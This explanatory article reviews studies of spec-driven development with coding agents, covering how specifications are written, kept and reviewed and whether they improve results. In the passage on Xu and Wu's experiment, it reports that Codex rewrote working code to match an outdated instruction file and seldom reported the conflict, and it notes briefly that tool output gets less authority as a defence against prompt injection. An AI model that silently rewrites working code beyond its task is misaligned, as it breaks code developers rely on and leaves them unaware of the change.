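Developers disagree about how much of this process is worth the effort. In April 2026, the software consultancy Thoughtworks saw two camps forming. Some teams gave coding agents little structure and relied on the agents to keep improving, while others favoured defined workflows and detailed specifications. Most of the published evidence for the second approach came from companies that sell or promote the tools.

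The broadest study of actual practice is *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, by Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Google. They analysed 154 Reddit posts and comments, 99 of them relevant, and interviewed 21 practitioners. Eight had released a tool for spec-driven development, and the other 13 were tool users.

The researchers also built SpecMine, a corpus of 470,795 specification files from 73,030 public GitHub repositories. Of these files, 99.7% first appeared in 2025 or later. Many of the repositories are homework, abandoned experiments or the output of a single app generator, so the researchers analysed only 266 of the more active and popular ones. Each had at least ten stars (bookmarks from GitHub users) and at least ten commits (saved changes) that touched a specification. OpenSpec and Spec Kit produced 89% of the files in this sample,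 so the results mostly describe those two tools.

### What public specifications look like

| Question | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| What do specifications contain? | 77.6% include implementation detail. | A language model's reading of 1,000 documents |
| What are they for? | 82.0% describe new features. | The same reading |
| Who writes them? | 98.3% have one recorded author. | Commit histories |
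| How often do people revise them? | 81.5% have one recorded commit. | Commit histories |

Implementation detail filled at least one section in 58.2% of specifications. Three-quarters of the specifications with such detail named classes, functions, files, data structures or library versions. A function name in a specification goes out of date as soon as someone renames the function, and OpenSpec and Spec Kit both tell users to leave such details out.

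The emphasis on new features matches what participants told the researchers. Most used specifications selectively, skipping them for bugs, small changes and one-off scripts. One participant said there was no time for the process when a live system needed an urgent fix. But such a fix can make an earlier specification out of date by changing behaviour it describes.

Only 1.7% of the files had more than one recorded author, partly because 81.5% had only one commit, and a file with one commit normally has one recorded author. Among files with more than one commit, about 9% had multiple authors (1.7 / 18.5). The recorded author is whoever committed the file, who may not have written it, since agents drafted most of the interviewees' specifications. Colleagues may have discussed files outside the repository, but there was little discussion in the repository itself, and bots wrote 68.5% of the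 inline comments on specifications.

A specification with only one recorded commit hasn't necessarily been neglected either. OpenSpec moves the specification of a finished change to an archive, and the researchers' histories omit commits made before a file was moved. Just over half the files in the sample are archived changes, which nobody is supposed to revise. The researchers did not compare the specifications with the code, so their study can't show whether the specifications are out of date.

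### Tool makers and tool users

The interviews showed several differences between the people who build these tools and the people who use them:

| Question | Tool makers | Tool users |
|---|---|---|
| What belongs in a specification? | Most include only what to build. | Most also include how to build it. |
| When is one worth writing? | Some decide by risk or uncertainty. | Most who explained their choice decide by the size or complexity of the task. |
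| Who reads it? | Some read every specification in full. | Most read only parts or have another agent review it. |
| What happens to it afterwards? | Most keep it up to date. | Some update it, some archive it and some discard it. |
| How does it affect mental effort? | Some find a short specification easier to review than code. | Several find long specifications written by agents tiring to read. |

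The table covers only 21 interviewees, so it shows that these differences exist but not how common they are. The participants who read specifications in full mostly worked in organisations where product managers and senior engineers reviewed specifications together, so the organisation may matter more than whether someone makes tools.

When one agent writes the specification, the code and the tests, a person who reads only part of that work may miss a mistake that all three share. Most participants who set or checked the acceptance criteria, or reviewed the agent's tests, did not describe verification as a problem. This is only an association, but it suggests that a person with limited time should read the acceptance criteria first.

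### Benefits, costs and people who saw no gain

Most participants reported that specifications made agents more reliable. Tool users described better code, less rework and longer tasks that needed less supervision. Some also realised what they had not yet decided when they read an agent's draft. In the few organisations where specifications passed between developers and other roles, people reported a better shared understanding. One product owner told a participant, "Now I see what my developers are doing."

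Developer-only teams saw smaller benefits from sharing specifications, and some noticed little change. Participants who introduced the practice on their own often struggled to convince colleagues, partly because the extra work was obvious and the benefits were hard to demonstrate.

Planning uses the most resources. One participant complained that the plan used 80% of the tokens. A team on Reddit that compared specifications with direct prompting found that runs with specifications typically used two to three times as many tokens and took about twice as long. After months of use, the team wrote, "We couldn't prove it improved the code." Another participant found direct prompting far better than detailed plans.

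Participants could not tell how much of the improvement came from specifications and how much from better models. A team that adopted Spec Kit in March and a stronger model in June would probably have seen fewer failures by July, whatever it wrote in its specifications. One participant attributed the improvement largely to the models.

Agarwal and colleagues suggest another explanation: the benefit comes from thinking through the task, and the agent may not need the resulting document. They propose comparing three conditions: no specification, a specification the developer writes but withholds from the agent, and a specification the agent receives. Suppose 40 out of 100 exports are wrong in the first condition, 25 in the second and 20 in the third. Writing the specification would then prevent 15 of the errors, and giving it to the agent would prevent only five more. If results like these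 were typical, a team could get most of the benefit from a ten-minute discussion before prompting.

### Does specifying first improve the result?

Hill's 2026 working paper, *Does Spec-Driven Development Reduce Defects?*, examines 88,052 pull requests from 119 open-source repositories. According to Agarwal and colleagues, Hill identifies specified work by signs such as a linked issue, a reference to a design document or structured requirements in the pull request's description. They consider Hill's results not directly comparable with their own because these signs differ from the specification files that tools generate.

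A pull request linked to the shop's original two-sentence ticket would show one of Hill's signs of specified work, even though the ticket leaves nearly everything undecided. Teams that link issues may also review code more carefully, which would reduce defects, or record bugs more thoroughly, which would make defects seem more common. The same caution applies to Sayagh's study of GitHub issues and to the EPIC comparison by Claudino and colleagues.

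Experiments avoid some of these problems by giving the same tasks to the same model. Taghavi and Bhavani (2026), in *Spec Kit Agents*, had an agent build 32 features in five open-source projects. In half the runs it started coding immediately, and in the other half it first wrote a specification, a plan and a task list. They also tried both methods with extra checks in which the agent searched the repository before each stage and validated its work afterwards. A second model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored the results from 1 to 5 for completeness, correctness, style and maintainability:

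| Method | Without extra checks | With extra checks |
|---|---|---|
| Start coding immediately | 3.46 | 3.50 |
| Write a specification, plan and task list first | 3.51 | 3.66 |

Without the extra checks, specifying first added 0.05 points, which is too little to matter. It lowered the average in two of the five projects and raised it in the other three. Runs that combined specifications and checks did best, but they had a 90-minute limit, compared with 40 minutes for runs that started coding immediately. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the extra time.

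The judge's scores are also uncertain. The judge preferred the specified version with extra checks, but when people compared pairs of results from six tasks without knowing which was which, they chose the version without the checks 19 times, chose the version with them eight times, and called 33 comparisons a tie. The agents approved their own plans automatically, so nobody corrected misunderstandings before coding began. The experiment therefore tests whether agents benefit from writing documents for themselves, and leaves out the discussion that some interviewees valued most.

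Smaller experiments suggest that some of the apparent benefit of specifications comes from having the model reason before it writes code. InfoQ's *When Spec-Driven Development Pays Off*, an article about its author's own study, compares three ways of writing single functions with two strong models. The pass rate was 59% when the models were asked for code immediately, 95% when they were asked to reason about edge cases first, and 92% when they were asked to write a specification first. Without the reasoning condition, the comparison would have attributed a 33-point gain to the specification, even though reasoning alone could produce it.

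On a harder task, a banking service with 20 invariants, a weak model's pass rate was 23.8% both with a direct request and with a single prompt that asked for a specification followed by code. The rate rose to 45% when the model wrote the specification first and the code in a separate step. That result comes from only about four runs per method, and chance could explain it (p ≈ 0.18). The separate step also gave the model a second attempt at the problem, so a fair comparison would let it write the code twice without a specification.

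A strong model gained only about two points on the banking task because it could already do the task well. Any specification that mainly helps a weak model reason may likewise add little for a strong one. The shop's rule that refunds count on the date of issue will still help, because even a perfect model can't work out which date the staff prefer.

### Specifications as an aid to reviewers

The InfoQ article also reports a test of whether a specification helps people review code. Five developers each reviewed two versions of the banking service, one with the specification and design documents and one with only a description of its public interface. Both versions contained known departures from the specification, 11 in one and 10 in the other. Each developer worked alone and could not run the code.

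| Measure | With the specification | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Known faults found | 52.5% | 51.8% |
| Findings tied to a specific requirement | 81% | 0% |
| Time per review | 48 minutes | 27 minutes |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 | 4.2 | 3.4 |

Reviewers with the specification took 22 minutes longer and found about as many faults as those without it. The difference in the second row is partly due to the study's design, since reviewers without a specification had no requirement to cite. Still, citing a requirement settles arguments. Reviewers without the specification often could not tell whether a behaviour was intended.

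Five people are too few for firm conclusions. The article reports p = 0.043 for the differences in time and citations, the lowest value its approximate test can give with five reviewers. An exact two-sided test can't go below 2 × 0.5⁵ = 0.0625, so even perfect agreement among the five would miss the usual threshold of 0.05. A repeat with 90 reviews by language models showed the same pattern, and the models found 37.6% of faults with the specification and 37.7% without it.

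Banking software may also be unusually easy to review without a specification. Any developer knows that a transfer must not create money, but a reviewer couldn't tell from the code that the shop's 366-day limit was deliberate. Specifications may help reviewers find more faults in software whose rules are less familiar.

So far, most studies of larger projects are case studies. Abdo and Brom describe one by Abenhaim, in which an agent changed a basic rule of a 717,725-line codebase. The agent revised its specification 14 times before coding, and 31 rounds of checking led to 201 fixes before a person ran the program. The process caught many mistakes, but without a second attempt that used direct prompting, nobody can tell how many of them would have happened anyway, or whether ordinary testing would have caught them sooner.

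### Keeping, archiving or discarding a specification

The practitioners in the Carnegie Mellon and Google study do one of three things with a specification once the code is finished. Some maintain a *living specification*, as spec-anchored teams do. Others keep an *accumulated change record*, adding a new specification for each change to all the old ones. A few discard the specification and rely on acceptance tests, an issue tracker or notes in the code folders.

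Suppose the shop decides a year later to allow exports of two full years, or up to 731 days. Each practice handles the old limit in R3 differently:

| Practice | What the developers do | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Living specification | Change 366 to 731 in R3 | They forget, and R3 contradicts the code. |
| Accumulated change record | Add a file with the new limit and keep the old one | An agent finds the old file and treats it as current. |
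| Discarding | Change the code and the test | Nobody remembers why there was a limit. |

OpenSpec keeps a living specification and an archive of changes, both in folders that an agent can search. Kiro keeps a living specification for each feature and leaves its history to version control. Spec Kit lets the team choose. An archive can show a developer how a rule developed, but it also exposes agents to more outdated text. It may not explain the rule, because Agarwal and colleagues found that most archived records describe what changed but not why.

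Code and specification can disagree for two reasons. In *implementation drift*, the agent doesn't follow the specification. In *specification decay*, the code changes later and nobody updates the specification. For example, the specification may require a session to expire after 30 minutes while the code allows 60. The code is wrong if an agent misread the requirement, but the specification is wrong if the team later chose 60 minutes. A test can reveal the disagreement, but a person has to know whether the 60-minute limit was deliberate.

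### When agents follow an outdated file

In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) tested what agents do when they find such a disagreement. They built 40 small Python projects in which the standing instructions asked for one convention and all the existing code used another. For example, the instructions might ask for progress messages with `print` in a project that had moved to a logging library. Claude Code (with Claude Sonnet 5.5) and Codex (with GPT-6 Sol) each added a feature to every project. The feature request did not mention the conventions.

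Each agent did every task twice in two conditions, making 320 runs. In one condition, the user's instruction file also included a sentence telling the agent to follow the existing code if the documentation disagreed with it, and to report every disagreement.

| Result | Claude Code, without the sentence | Claude Code, with it | Codex, without the sentence | Codex, with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices that followed the existing code | 7.5% | 94.4% | 0.8% | 88.3% |
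| Runs in which the agent reported a conflict | 79 of 80 | 80 of 80 | 2 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Runs in which the agent rewrote existing code | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Runs that passed all tests | 100% | 100% | 78.8% | 100% |

Without the sentence, both agents mostly followed the outdated file, even though Claude Code almost always noticed the conflict. Codex rarely mentioned it, and in a quarter of its runs it rewrote working code to match the file. The original tests then failed in 17 of those 20 runs. In one project, the instructions led Codex to replace a named list of columns with plain text values, and the tests could no longer load the list.

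Xu and Wu attribute this to how agents receive information. The agent's software presents the instruction file as instructions from the user and code as tool output. Developers train models to give tool output less authority so that malicious text in a web page or file can't take control of an agent. The experiment fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, because a direct instruction to follow the code would probably change the agent's behaviour whatever the original cause.

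If the explanation is right, the result may apply less strongly to old specifications. An agent that finds an archived specification during a search receives it as tool output, with no more authority than the code. But if a developer tells the agent to follow a specification, its text becomes closer to an instruction. So the risk is probably greatest when standing instructions direct the agent to a folder with both current and archived specifications.

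Outdated instructions are common enough to be a practical concern. Xu and Wu cite a study of 441 company repositories in which 73.8% of AI configuration files had never changed after their first commit. They also found that an agent instruction file in Supabase, an open-source database platform, specified patterns from version 18 of the React library for 13 days after the platform's dashboard moved to version 19.

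Their sentence is an easy precaution for coding style but would be dangerous as a general rule for specifications. In all 40 projects, the file was wrong and the code was right. But suppose a later change to the shop's export breaks R8 and lets customers download each other's orders. An agent that always follows the existing code would treat the leak as normal behaviour and might copy it into the next feature.

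The shop's standing instructions can treat the two cases differently. For conventions such as logging, the agent follows the existing code and reports the difference. If the code contradicts a numbered requirement, the agent stops and asks which is correct. The developers keep R1 to R12 in one current file and move older versions out of the folders that agents normally search. Xu and Wu did not test this division, so the shop should try it on a copy of the project with one deliberate error in the code and another in the specification.

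### What each kind of study can show

The methods behind these findings answer different questions, and none of them measures the whole effect of specifications on a team:

| Study design | Examples | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repository mining | SpecMine, EPIC and Hill's study | What people commit, how often they revise it, and which features of projects occur together | Who read a specification, what happened in private, or whether better specifications caused better code |
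| Interviews and online discussions | The 21 interviews and the Reddit posts | Why people write or skip specifications, and costs that leave no trace in a repository | How common an experience is, or how much of an improvement came from newer models |
| Case studies | Abdo and Brom | How a particular workflow succeeds or fails, step by step | What would have happened without the workflow |
| Benchmarks | Taghavi and Bhavani | How the same model performs on the same tasks with different methods | The value of discussion between people, upkeep over several years, or any quality that the tests and judges miss |
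| Controlled experiments | Xu and Wu, the reviewer study in InfoQ, and Onagh and Nayebi's experiment with templates | Whether changing one thing affects the result when everything else stays the same | Whether the effect is as large in bigger projects, with other models or among experienced teams |
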